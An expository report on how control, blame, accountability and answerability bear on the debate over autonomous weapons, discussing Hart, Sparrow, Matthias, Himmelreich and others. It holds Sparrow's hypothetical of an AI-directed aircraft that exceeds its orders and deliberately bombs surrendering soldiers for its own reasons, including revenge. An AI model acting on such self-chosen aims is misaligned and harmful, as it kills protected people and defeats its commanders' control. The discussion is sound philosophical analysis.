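# Control, responsibility, accountability and answerability in the debate over autonomous weapons

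## What control, responsibility, accountability and answerability each mean

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. People who discuss such weapons usually describe the human role by a person's place in the "loop", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. A person is in the loop if the system can find and track a target but attacks only when that person authorises it. A person is on the loop if the system attacks by itself while that person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop if the system, once running, attacks without anyone able to step in. A weapon with someone on the loop still counts as autonomous, because it needs no further human act to fire.

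It is unclear to what extent fully autonomous weapons already exist, according to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a book chapter on whether AI can leave a harm with no one to blame for it. Its example is the Kargu-2, a drone described in a report by a United Nations panel of experts on Libya. The drone may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers without a data link to an operator.

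Philosophers were debating autonomous weapons before states began discussing them at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014. Throughout the debate, people have worried that nobody may be responsible if an autonomous weapon kills people it should not have killed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that no one could fairly be blamed for a robot's war crime. Human-rights lawyers have asked whom a court could convict. Many governments have proposed "meaningful human control" as the solution, though the standard has several competing definitions.

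Four notions help to separate these worries. Control is the capacity to direct, limit or prevent an outcome. Responsibility, unless qualified, means moral responsibility for a harm, or being someone it is fitting to blame for it. Accountability means being subject to an institution that can judge one's conduct and impose a sanction. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those entitled to ask.

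### Hart's drunken captain

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart tells an invented story in which the word "responsible" changes its sense with almost every sentence. A sea captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship. There are rumours that he is insane, but the doctors consider him responsible for his actions. He behaves irresponsibly throughout the voyage, and his career shows that he is not a responsible person. He always insists that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court finds him responsible for his negligence, a civil court holds him legally responsible for the lives and property lost, and he is morally responsible for many deaths.

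Deborah G. Johnson's encyclopedia article *Responsibility* sets out the four senses of responsibility that Hart drew from the example of a ship's captain. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as the captain's duty to keep the people on board safe. Causal responsibility means being a cause, so storms can have it. Capacity responsibility is the mental ability to understand and control one's behaviour, which the doctors found the captain had. Liability responsibility belongs to whoever must pay damages, make compensation or, sometimes, explain what happened.

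This last category is too broad for weapons, because a state can compensate a family without explaining the strike, or explain it without compensating anyone. It helps to treat liability to compensate, a duty to pay for harm that may exist without fault, as a separate category. Johnson gives the example of strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for the harm from a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe.

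People make the captain's excuse about the storms with machines too. Even if the storms were a cause of the wreck, the captain may still be to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, which also uses a captain and a shipwreck, observes that when we call the captain responsible, we single out the person who ought to answer for the result, without denying that there were many other causes. Likewise, even if a weapon's software picked the target, that alone does not settle whether a person is to blame.

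At the start of the voyage in Hart's story, the captain is responsible in a forward-looking sense, because he has duties he has yet to perform. After the wreck he is responsible in a backward-looking sense, for what he did or failed to do. In *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, Robert Merrihew Adams (2014) writes that a captain has a forward-looking responsibility to get the ship and its people safely to their destination, not just to try. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon has responsibilities of this sort, such as supervising it and keeping it away from civilians. If civilians die anyway, the officer has fallen short of the outcome that the role called for, but may not be to blame, since he or she may have done everything that anyone could ask.

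### Control and the conditions of blame

Control comes in degrees, and a person can have it at one time and not at another. A commander who decides where and for how long a weapon may operate has some control over whom it hits. So does the engineer who defines what the system will treat as a target. An operator with a working abort switch has control while there is still time to press it, even if he never does. The claim that "no one had control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a time, because someone who could do nothing during the last ten seconds of an attack may have been able to prevent it the day before.

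Blame requires more than control. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) list three conditions for blaming someone who has failed to meet an obligation. They add that philosophers widely agree on the list but disagree about the details.

- Moral agency: the person can recognise moral reasons and act on them.
- Control: the person performed the act or caused the consequence.
- Knowledge: the person knew that the act was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences, or should have known.

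The control condition needs a broad reading to cover omissions and orders. An officer who orders a killing is to blame for it even if they never fired a shot, so *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats giving the order as enough causal involvement.

A person who seems to meet all three conditions may still not be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks sort the defeaters of blame into justifications, excuses and exemptions. A justification means that a weightier obligation overrode the one the person broke, so the person did no wrong, as when a medic leaves one casualty to save another who is closer to death. An excuse is a feature of the situation, such as coercion or ignorance that was not the person's fault. A pilot who bombs a clinic because an enemy agent falsified the coordinates has an excuse. An exemption applies to someone who lacks the capacity for moral agency, such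 as a small child who has picked up a rifle.

On most views, the exemption covers the weapon itself. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks consider autonomous machines "minimal agents", which act on something like beliefs and goals but cannot respond to moral considerations. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. On its account, blame makes sense only for something that others' reactions can affect, mentally or physically, and present machines cannot be affected in this way. In practice, then, the search for someone to blame is limited to humans.

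On the night of the wreck, the captain may have been too drunk to steer, and so may have lacked control of the ship. Nobody thinks this excuses him, because he could have stayed sober. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame. A person who lacks control at the time of the harm may still be to blame for it because they could have prevented it earlier. If this is right, and it seems hard to deny in the captain's case, then a lack of control at the moment of attack is weak evidence that no one is to blame. One would also have to look at the people who tested, bought and deployed the weapon.

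Even after considering everyone involved, we may find no one to blame. Suppose that the engineers tested properly, the commander took every reasonable precaution, and the weapon hit a house because of a fault that no one could have foreseen. That is an accident, and blame is not fitting. A responsibility gap, in the usual sense, is instead a situation in which blame for a harm seems fitting but no one can fairly be blamed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there are no responsibility gaps and that the real problem is control gaps. In their sense, a control gap exists when an artificial agent causes things to happen but lacks the moral control (the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them) that it ought to have or at least imitate. Meaningful human control is one of four ways they suggest of closing such a gap. For weapons, it is convenient to use "control gap" more broadly, for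 any case in which the control actually exercised over a system falls short of what morality requires.

A responsibility gap is also different from not knowing whom to blame. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The bow doors had stayed open, a crewman had gone to sleep, nobody had checked the doors, and the design of the ship made matters worse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, which discusses the case, concludes that several people were morally responsible, although it was very hard to find out how much of the fault belonged to each. Modern weapons involve at least as many people as a ferry does, so we should expect this difficulty often, whether or not true gaps exist.

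Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), think that writers on the responsibility gap talk past each other because they start from different theories of what makes someone responsible. On the first theory, responsibility depends on facts about a person's control and knowledge, which our resentment or indignation at best reflects. On the second, which goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, being responsible depends on our practices of resenting people and holding them responsible. Among the seven authors Oimann and Tollon examined, all who believe in the gap hold the first theory, and they found no one who combined that belief with the Strawsonian view. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, because if responsibility consists in meeting fixed conditions, it is easy to imagine a case in which nobody meets them. The conditions of blame listed above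 lean towards the first theory, so using them does not bias this section against the gap argument.

### The conditions of accountability and answerability

Someone is accountable only if institutions provide a forum to hear the case, a standard for judging it, and a possible sanction. A court martial applying military law provides all three. One can check whether these exist without settling who was at fault.

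The most developed definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens needed a definition precise enough to test whether the European Union suffers from "accountability deficits".

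Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of a sanction. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes it because he thinks it distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. The sanction only has to be possible, so an officer whom a court martial acquits was still accountable.

Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanction" because he wants to include ombudsmen, who often have no power to punish, and informal effects such as a ruined public image. For autonomous weapons, it seems better to use the stricter notion, which requires that an institution be able to impose a sanction. Otherwise bad press about an air strike would be enough to make the air force accountable. Few of the people who complain of an accountability gap (where a wrongful harm occurs but no institution can sanction anyone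 for it) would accept that.

Answerability requires someone entitled to ask for reasons, such as an investigating officer, a legislature or, many would say, the family of the dead, and someone able to give them. The ability to give reasons is central to the legal philosopher John Gardner's account in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008), which describes basic responsibility as the ability to explain oneself as a rational being. He holds that one can do so only by offering a justification ("I had good enough reasons to do it") or an excuse ("I did not, but I had good reason to be so frightened, and that is why I did it"). A person who fails to give an acceptable account is still responsible in this basic sense if he or she can give an intelligible one.

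Gardner contrasts this with explanations that leave reasons out. Suppose that A hits B, and B falls and knocks C over. B can explain to C how it happened but can't offer a reason for it. Gardner remarks that B might as well have been a fridge. A weapon's log may be an explanation of this kind. It may show that a sensor reading matched a stored pattern and that the weapon then fired a missile. From this we can learn what caused the attack, but not what anyone took to be a good reason for it. To learn that, we have to ask the person who chose the pattern or the person who decided that a match was good enough grounds to kill.

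Gardner also argues that philosophers have focused too much on blame. He quotes J. R. Lucas, who observed that in ordinary life we often care less about blaming people than about understanding why they did what they did. Answerability therefore matters apart from blame. A family may want to know why a missile hit their house even if they accept that nobody did wrong, and a conviction might not tell them.

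### Having one without another

A person can have one of control, responsibility, accountability and answerability while lacking another, which is the clearest evidence that they are four distinct notions. Simple military examples that involve no autonomous weapons are enough to show this.

A person can control an outcome without being to blame for it. For example, a commander orders a strike on an arms depot after careful surveillance, and she can call it off at any time. She does not know that a family has taken shelter there that night, and no reasonable check would have revealed it. She controls the outcome, but her ignorance excuses her because it is not her fault.

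A person can be to blame for an act without ever being punished for it. For example, an officer might have prisoners shot, knowing that it is wrong and without being forced to do it. He is fully to blame, but he will never face a judge if his own government protects him and no other court has jurisdiction.

A person can be sanctioned without being to blame. Suppose a warship runs aground while its captain is asleep. The captain had trained the crew well and left proper orders, but the officer on watch ignored them. The navy still removes the captain from command, because it holds captains to the standard that their ships do not run aground. One might think this unfair, or a sensible way to keep captains careful. Either way, there was a forum, a standard and a sanction, but no moral fault on the captain's part.

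A person can owe an account of their actions without having done wrong. If a soldier at a checkpoint justifiably shoots a driver who was about to detonate a bomb, he must still tell the investigating officer what happened and why. He cannot refuse on the ground that he was in the right, because the investigation is meant to determine whether he was.

### The same words in other vocabularies

Authors also use "accountability" and "answerability" in other senses, and some of the most influential use them in conflicting ways.

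Moral philosophers have often used "accountability" to mean openness to blame. Gary Watson's *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) distinguished this from a milder kind of judgement, aretaic appraisal, which assesses the virtues and vices that someone's conduct reveals. One can think a colleague cowardly, for example, without holding him to any demand. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argued that a full theory of moral responsibility has to explain all three notions in its title. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others.

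Accountability in Watson's and Shoemaker's sense does not require an institution. The officer who had the prisoners shot is accountable in this sense because he is open to blame. He is not accountable in Bovens's sense, because no forum has the power to judge him. The sentence "no one is accountable for this strike" could therefore mean that no one deserves blame or that no forum has the power to judge. These problems call for different remedies, since a new tribunal would help only with the second.

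"Answerability" is also used in different senses. Smith (2012), in an article also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replied to Shoemaker that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, people are answerable for whatever reflects their judgements about what is worthwhile or important. This includes their contempt, their fears and even many things they fail to notice, since these usually reflect what they think matters. They are not answerable for their height, because it would make no sense to demand that they justify it. Smith treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as answerability in cases where a person has violated an obligation to someone else.

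Shoemaker and Smith disagree, for example, about the mother of a serial killer who still cares for her son although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her love reflects on her but rests on no judgement, so there is no point in demanding that she justify it. Smith suspects that it rests on reasons, namely their shared history, and notes that a mother who gave the baby up at birth would presumably feel no such attachment. She admits that she sees no rational way to settle the matter.

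The legal philosopher R. A. Duff uses the word differently. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), he treats responsibility as being called to answer for something, to someone with the standing to call. His model is a criminal trial, where the defendant has to answer to the court for the offence but may escape conviction by offering a good defence. Smith's answerability doesn't require anyone to do the calling. She says that a person is open to demands for justification only "in principle", and that there may be nobody in a position to make them.

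Smith and Duff would differ over a programmer who, out of indifference, never tests how a targeting system behaves near schools. On Smith's account, he is already answerable, because the omission reflects how little he cared. On Duff's, we must first ask to whom he has to answer, and there may be no good answer if he works for a contractor in a country that investigates nothing. Like Duff's account, the definition of answerability above requires someone entitled to ask, and like Gardner's, it requires someone able to respond. Smith's notion is closer to what this report calls responsibility.

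### Why people run them together, and five inferences

These terms are confused partly because of careless writing, but also because their meanings overlap. Johnson reports that English speakers generally define responsibility as being "answerable or accountable", which explains one of the four terms by using two of the others. Translation makes the problem worse. Bovens notes that French, Spanish, German, Dutch and Japanese, among others, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not yet distinguish it from "responsibility". French and Spanish are official languages of the United Nations, so negotiators may find that a distinction in the English draft is hard to translate.

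People who find one of these notions tend to assume the next, mainly because the notions are connected and often occur together. Control is one of the conditions of blame. Criminal punishment normally presupposes blame, as courts generally require a guilty state of mind before convicting anyone of a serious crime. Explaining oneself is part of being held to account. In Bovens's scheme, the actor has to give an explanation before the forum can judge it.

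Such an assumption, here called a linking premise, is the claim one must add to infer one of the four notions, or its absence, from another. It is sometimes correct, but it needs its own support. Gardner credits Hart and the American philosopher Joel Feinberg with showing that much writing on responsibility had shifted from one sense of the word to another, so that improbable claims went unnoticed. Writing out the linking premise can help readers notice such claims. Five inferences are especially common in the debate over autonomous weapons.

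1. No one had control, so no one is to blame. The linking premise is that blame requires control at the moment of the harm. The drunken captain is a counterexample. With a weaker premise, that blame requires control at some time or other, the inference may go through, but then one has to show that nobody had control earlier either.

2. No one is to blame, so no one can face a sanction. This needs the premise that institutions may sanction only the blameworthy. That is roughly true of prison sentences for serious crimes. It is not true of removal from command, or of every fine on a company.

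3. A human was in control, so there is a human to blame. Here the missing premise is that the person also met the other conditions: that he or she knew or should have known what would happen, and had no justification, excuse or exemption. The commander who struck the depot had control and was not to blame.

4. Someone has paid, so responsibility is settled. For this to work, payment would have to show who was at fault, or else discharge the fault. Strict liability shows that a duty to pay can exist where there was no fault at all, so the payment alone cannot tell us whether anyone was to blame, or whether anyone who was has been dealt with.

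5. A record exists, so someone has answered. This assumes that the record contains reasons, and that a person has put them before someone entitled to ask. Bovens makes the corresponding point about open government. Transparency may supply a forum with the information it needs, but it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it.

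## Sparrow's argument that no one can be blamed for a robot's war crime

Robert Sparrow's argument about robot war crimes depends on a claim about control that first appeared in work on machines that learn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine between its operator and its manufacturer. The operator is responsible if the machine behaves according to its manual, because she knew what to expect and so had control over it. Otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, we blame a man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle, but if the candle explodes, we blame its manufacturer.

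Matthias argued that learning machines upset this division. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which no one can read as a list of rules, so its makers have to test it to find out what it will do. If it keeps learning by trial and error after delivery, the test results go out of date, and some errors are unavoidable because the system improves by making them. Suppose such a network runs the lifts in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to bear responsibility for them, and he called this the responsibility gap.

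Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together and starts with two accounts of what a responsible person is. The first concerns answerability, and holds that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs. The second concerns blame, and holds that she is rightly open to reactions such as resentment and praise. An engineer at the lift company may be able to explain why she let the lifts go on learning without deserving resentment for it.

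Matthias also describes a loss that creates no responsibility gap. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. It is not obvious why the lift's failure is different, and the same question arises for weapons.

### The bombing of the surrendering soldiers

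Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the machine does not misidentify the soldiers or confuse its orders, and that it knows the likely consequences. It also has reasons for the bombing. Perhaps guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or the bombing would frighten other enemy soldiers who are watching, or the machine is avenging robots that the enemy destroyed. Sparrow adds that these reasons may only be an observer's way of describing the result of a calculation. A human who did this would immediately be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

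Sparrow's argument is only about machines that learn from experience, revise their own aims and choose their own targets. He thinks "fire and forget" missiles, which pursue a target without further guidance, raise no new moral questions. A drone that attacks whatever matches a stored radar signature is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, but it may be closer to these missiles than to the machine in his example.

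His argument has roughly the following steps.

1. A means of war is permissible only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what the weapon chose to do.
3. The commanding officer who sent the weapon is not responsible for it either.
4. Nor is the weapon itself.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So no one is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

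Sparrow allows that the programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and then those who use it anyway have taken on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

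Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and she is responsible if they kill the wrong people because she decided to fire. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. The more autonomous the weapon, the greater the risk of punishing her for decisions she did not control.

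Sparrow holds that it makes sense to blame a robot only if it makes sense to punish it, and that only someone who can suffer can be punished. We could lock the robot up, damage it or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if its suffering could move us to pity, and if we would owe it something should we later find that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. A machine that met these conditions would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a soldier's, so there would be little point in sending it to war in place of our soldiers.

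Sparrow compares autonomous weapons most closely to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that his commander doesn't control, yet he is too young to bear responsibility for them. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will likewise be too independent for us to attribute their acts to anyone else, but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. He concedes that we could decide to hold the commander responsible, but thinks this would be unjust. He therefore concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

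Sparrow does not defend step 5. The officials who bought the weapon or the minister who approved its use might be to blame, although Sparrow's reasons for excusing the programmers and the commander would often excuse them too.

### Why someone should have to be responsible

Sparrow gives two reasons for the first step. If war has any moral rules, he argues, the least we owe an enemy is that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill him. Otherwise we treat him as vermin, to be exterminated without a moral thought. He adds that the dead soldier's family are entitled to know why he died, including who is responsible and what that person's reasons were.

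Sparrow also thinks that the rules of war presuppose someone to whom they apply. The principle of discrimination, for example, requires combatants to distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. If no one is responsible for an attack, then no one has kept or broken this rule. In practice, if investigators can't identify the people responsible for war crimes, no one will be prosecuted, and armies will have less reason to restrain themselves.

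The requirement allows for accidents. Sparrow accepts that in any war no one will be responsible for some of the deaths, and he regards these as regrettable failures of justice. He objects only to weapons that by their nature typically leave no one responsible. He suggests that this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. The usual objection to mines is that they fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but we could also object that nobody decides who will die. This seems a real objection to laypeople as well as philosophers, and any reply to Sparrow should be able to explain it.

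### Three readings of "responsible"

Sparrow says he means moral and legal responsibility, not mere causation. This leaves open whether a responsible person is blameworthy, accountable or answerable. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's single responsibility gap into four: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active responsibility of those who build and use the technology. Sparrow's argument works only if "responsible" has the same meaning in every step, so we can test the argument with each meaning in turn.

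| Step | Blameworthy | Accountable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone must be responsible | Doubtful | Plausible | Very plausible |
| The programmers are not | Plausible if they tested properly and disclosed the risks | Depends on the law | Implausible |
| The commander is not | Plausible if she could not have expected the attack | Implausible if a military court can judge her | Implausible |
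| The machine is not | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

On the first reading, Sparrow's requirement is doubtful because he applies it to every death in war. A soldier who lawfully shoots an armed enemy is not to blame for anything, so fighting justly can't require that someone be to blame for each death. The requirement is still doubtful if we limit it to wrongful deaths. A careful pilot may bomb a clinic because of an error that no one could have discovered, and it is hard to see how finding someone to blame would have made her conduct more just.

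Most of Sparrow's reasons for the requirement are reasons to demand answerability. The clearest example is the family, who want to know who made the decision and why. The respect we owe an enemy can also naturally be understood this way, since a person who is ready to justify a killing treats the victim as someone owed a justification. Only the point about prosecutions requires accountability, and it also requires blame, insofar as criminal courts punish only the guilty.

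When Sparrow denies that the humans are responsible, by contrast, he is talking about blame. He excuses the programmers and the commander because it would be unfair to punish them for what they could not control. The programmers can still explain why they let the weapon learn in the field, and the commander can explain why she sent it to that valley on that day. She may also be accountable, if her superiors can remove her from command or a military court can try her. Whether the law provides for this is a separate question, which human-rights lawyers have raised under the name of the accountability gap.

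The requirement that someone be responsible for a robot's war crime is most plausible if "responsible" means answerable, but the denials that any particular party is responsible are most plausible if it means blameworthy. As it stands, Sparrow's argument appears to shift between these two meanings.

Sparrow can reply that the commander can explain why she sent the weapon, but not why it killed men who had already put up their hands. If the machine killed them out of revenge, no person can give that as their own reason, so the men's families would get only part of the answer they were owed. This seems right, but a family whose house was hit in an artillery barrage would also get only part of an answer. The officer could tell them why she opened fire, but not why a shell hit their house rather than the field beside it. Since Sparrow accepts artillery, he can't require a human reason for each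 death.

Sparrow could also weaken the requirement, so that behind every killing there must be someone who would be to blame if the decision to kill was bad and there was no excuse for it. This fits his remark that someone should be "capable of being held responsible", and it applies to lawful killings as well as to crimes. Much then depends on whether the commander can be to blame for the decision she did make, to deploy the weapon.

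### From no control over this strike to no blame

Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon has a 2% chance of misidentifying its target in each engagement, and that errors are independent. A commander who lets it carry out 50 engagements should expect one error, because 50 × 0.02 = 1. The chance of no errors is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%.

The commander can't predict which engagement will go wrong, so she may well not have controlled the strike that killed the wrong people. But she can foresee the rate of errors and limit the risk. If she stops the weapon after 25 engagements, the chance of at least one error falls to about 40%. If she keeps it to open desert, where it might err only 0.5% of the time, she can allow all 50 engagements with about a 22% chance of an error. She can also decide not to use it.

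Matthias dismisses statistics of this sort in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he writes, this is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. He is right that it guarantees nothing, but we often blame people for the risks they take without expecting them to know the outcome. We would blame someone who fires a rifle through a hedge beside a busy path, even though he does not know whether he will hit anyone.

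Sparrow accepts something similar for weapons of mass destruction. He says in a note that we hold the user responsible for all the deaths, partly because we can expect him to know that non-combatants will probably die. He doubts that the same is true of users of autonomous weapons, but it is true of the commander if she knows the error rate.

None of this shows that she is to blame. Taking a risk is wrong only if the risk is too great for the purpose, or if there was a safer way to achieve it. If the operation was necessary and human crews would have made two errors in the same 50 engagements, she may have chosen the best option available, even though one innocent person may have died. She may also have had the wrong figure. An error rate measured on a test range can be far lower than the rate in a crowded town, especially if the weapon has kept learning since the test. If she had reason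 to suspect this, she should not have relied on the figure; otherwise, she has an excuse.

The calculation is also about errors, which Sparrow's example excludes, but we can adapt the calculation by imagining a 2% chance that the machine will decide to massacre prisoners. A commander who knew this would be badly at fault for launching it. If neither she nor the engineers had any way of knowing, they could not have foreseen the massacre. In either case, the fact that the machine made the final decision is not enough on its own to clear her of blame.

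### What commanders control

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defends a similar distinction between particular strikes and risks. He changes Sparrow's case so that the drone wrongly identifies the surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets, and asks what the commander controlled. On his definition, she controls an outcome if she could give an order such that the outcome would occur if she gave it and not otherwise. This must hold in all relevantly similar situations, so a lucky hit is not enough.

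A commander who orders a drone to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls the bombing, provided the drone reliably does as ordered. If she instead orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, she does not control whether it bombs any particular target, because in a slightly different situation it would have attacked something else, or nothing. She does control whether there is a risk of bombing, since without her order there would be none.

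Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who has two captives and switches on a machine that kills one of them at random. The first captive dies. The killer didn't control which of them would die, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason. In Himmelreich's view, the killer's responsibility comes partly from his control over the wider outcome, that one captive or the other is killed. Himmelreich prefers this explanation to giving up the principle that responsibility requires control, which some philosophers reject.

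Himmelreich's conclusion is modest in one respect. He describes the wider outcome in the drone case as "some target is bombed or no target is bombed", which covers everything that could happen after the drone takes off, so a commander controls that outcome just by controlling whether to send the drone. Himmelreich accepts that his argument applies only to a commander who has this choice, and not to an officer whose superiors left her none. In practice, most commanders can also limit the place, time and number of attacks, which changes how likely an error is.

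Another difference between the commander and the killer is that the killer wants someone to die. Himmelreich answers with a second example, in which the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the rescue is risky, and the climber and one of the rangers die. The head of the team has to answer for the decision even if she is not to blame for it. Whether she is to blame depends on further facts, such as the evidence she had and whether she was reckless.

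Himmelreich shows convincingly enough that someone is answerable for the drone strike. This is a serious problem for Sparrow's argument if his requirement is about answerability. If it is about blame, Himmelreich has not shown that it is met, because a commander who took a reasonable risk is not blameworthy, and he does not claim that she is.

Sparrow might say that a machine's choice separates the commander from the deaths in a way that the scatter of shells does not. In *Robots and respect*, a later paper against these weapons, Sparrow (2016) suggests that even a machine that is not a full moral agent may have enough agency to interfere with the transmission of the operator's intention. But another agent's choice does not always clear the person who set things in motion of blame. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, makes this point with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier who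 murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and her family in Iraq. The army had waived Green's criminal record to enlist him. He told a combat stress team that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his superiors kept him on duty. Green was entirely to blame for what he did, and his superiors were also to blame for leaving him in a position to do it.

If a superior can share the blame for a crime that a morally responsible adult chose to commit, it would be odd if she were completely protected when the choice was made by a machine, which is not responsible for anything. Schieman expects new weapons to increase the burden on commanders, because commanders will need more foresight and competence to use them properly. But Green's superiors were at fault because they had so many warnings, so we cannot infer from the example whom to blame when there are none.

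### Whether the difficult cases are just accidents

Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, calls cases without warnings hard cases. In a hard case, the weapon does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. An engineer who programs a weapon to kill civilians presents an easy case, since he is using it as a tool for a crime. Oimann maps the debate by asking whether authors believe that responsibility gaps exist, whether they consider them a new moral problem, and whether they think the problem can be solved. She attributes part of the disagreement over whether gaps exist to authors having different activities in mind. One may be thinking about responsibility for designing a weapon, and another about responsibility for using it.

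Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that there are responsibility gaps, largely because of a dilemma. Either everyone involved has a good justification or excuse, so blame is not fitting, or someone is indirectly to blame for not preventing the harm earlier, and there is no gap in either case. They give the example of a factory where the safety officers fail to install a safeguard and a machine then injures a worker. The operators on the floor have an excuse, but the safety officers are indirectly to blame. Negligent engineers may similarly be to blame if a self-driving car causes an accident.

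They use the same reasoning to answer the fear that people will use machines to escape blame. A general who deploys an autonomous weapon so that no one will be to blame for a massacre has arranged the massacre and is to blame for it.

The dilemma works well against Sparrow's example. He stipulates what went on in the machine, but says little about what the engineers and the commander had reason to expect. Once we add those details, the case seems to be either negligence or an accident. But there are at least three possible objections to the dilemma.

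Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that it is incoherent to call blame fitting when there is nobody to receive it. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to attribute it, and there can't be a reason to do what is impossible. Their argument succeeds only if we accept their use of "fitting". Someone who defends responsibility gaps could instead mean, for example, that the killing was a wrong of a kind that normally has a culprit, and that something is missing when it has none.

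They would object to this as well, because it compares the machine with a human soldier, as Sparrow does when he says that a human would face charges. They think a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and that we see no gap when a young child does harm and nobody is to blame. Sparrow also compares the machine to a child, but he finds the comparison horrifying. It matters how the child came to be there. If a toddler knocks a vase off a windowsill, we can let the matter rest, but if a ten-year-old shoots a prisoner, we want to know who gave him the rifle. This supports the idea of indirect blame more than the idea that an absence of blame is nothing to worry about.

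There may also be gaps of degree. Suppose an engineer skips one minor test, and as a result the weapon kills forty people. She is to blame for something, but it is hard to believe that a small lapse could deserve the blame appropriate to a massacre. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention in a note that one could define a gap as blame that falls short of the severity of the event, and their dilemma does not rule this out. But ordinary carelessness with a gas stove can also kill forty people, so such gaps would not be unique to autonomous weapons.

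Daniel Tigard also denies the gap, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), but for a different reason. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technologies, as it has to other things. This is partly right, since we can still ask people to explain what their machines did and expect them to do better next time. But someone who thinks that nobody deserves blame for the bombing can agree, because showing that some of our practices of responsibility continue does not show that blame is among them.

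In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs complains that believers in responsibility gaps have not made clear when these gaps occur. He then supposes that they do occur and asks why this should worry us. He considers two main worries, that gaps would have bad consequences and that they would violate the rules of just conduct in war, and finds neither persuasive. Calderonio's *The Start Button Problem* (2025) lists Königs, along with Tigard, as rejecting the gap, but Königs's position is more guarded.

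We can test this by imagining that we live in a town where an army is about to fight. If it uses human crews, they will unlawfully kill four of our neighbours, and a soldier will be to blame for each death. If it uses autonomous weapons, they will kill one neighbour, and no one will be to blame. Most people would surely choose the autonomous weapons. Sparrow can reply that respect for persons depends on more than the number of deaths, and that there are some things we may not do to people even when the alternative is worse for them. That may be so, but it is hard to believe that having someone to blame justifies three more deaths. If the requirement is about blame, it seems to be one consideration among others rather than the fundamental condition Sparrow takes it to be.

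The consequences of having no one to blame are harder to assess. Officers may become less careful if they learn that no one is punished when a machine kills the wrong people. But this worry is mainly about sanctions and incentives, and an army could respond by disciplining officers for poor supervision, whether or not anyone was at fault for a particular strike.

### The wish to punish

John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) describes a problem that these replies may not solve. When something terrible happens, people want to see a culprit punished. In Himmelreich's summary, a retribution gap arises when people cannot satisfy this desire because there is no culpable wrongdoer. Danaher worried that people would then turn on scapegoats or lose confidence in the law.

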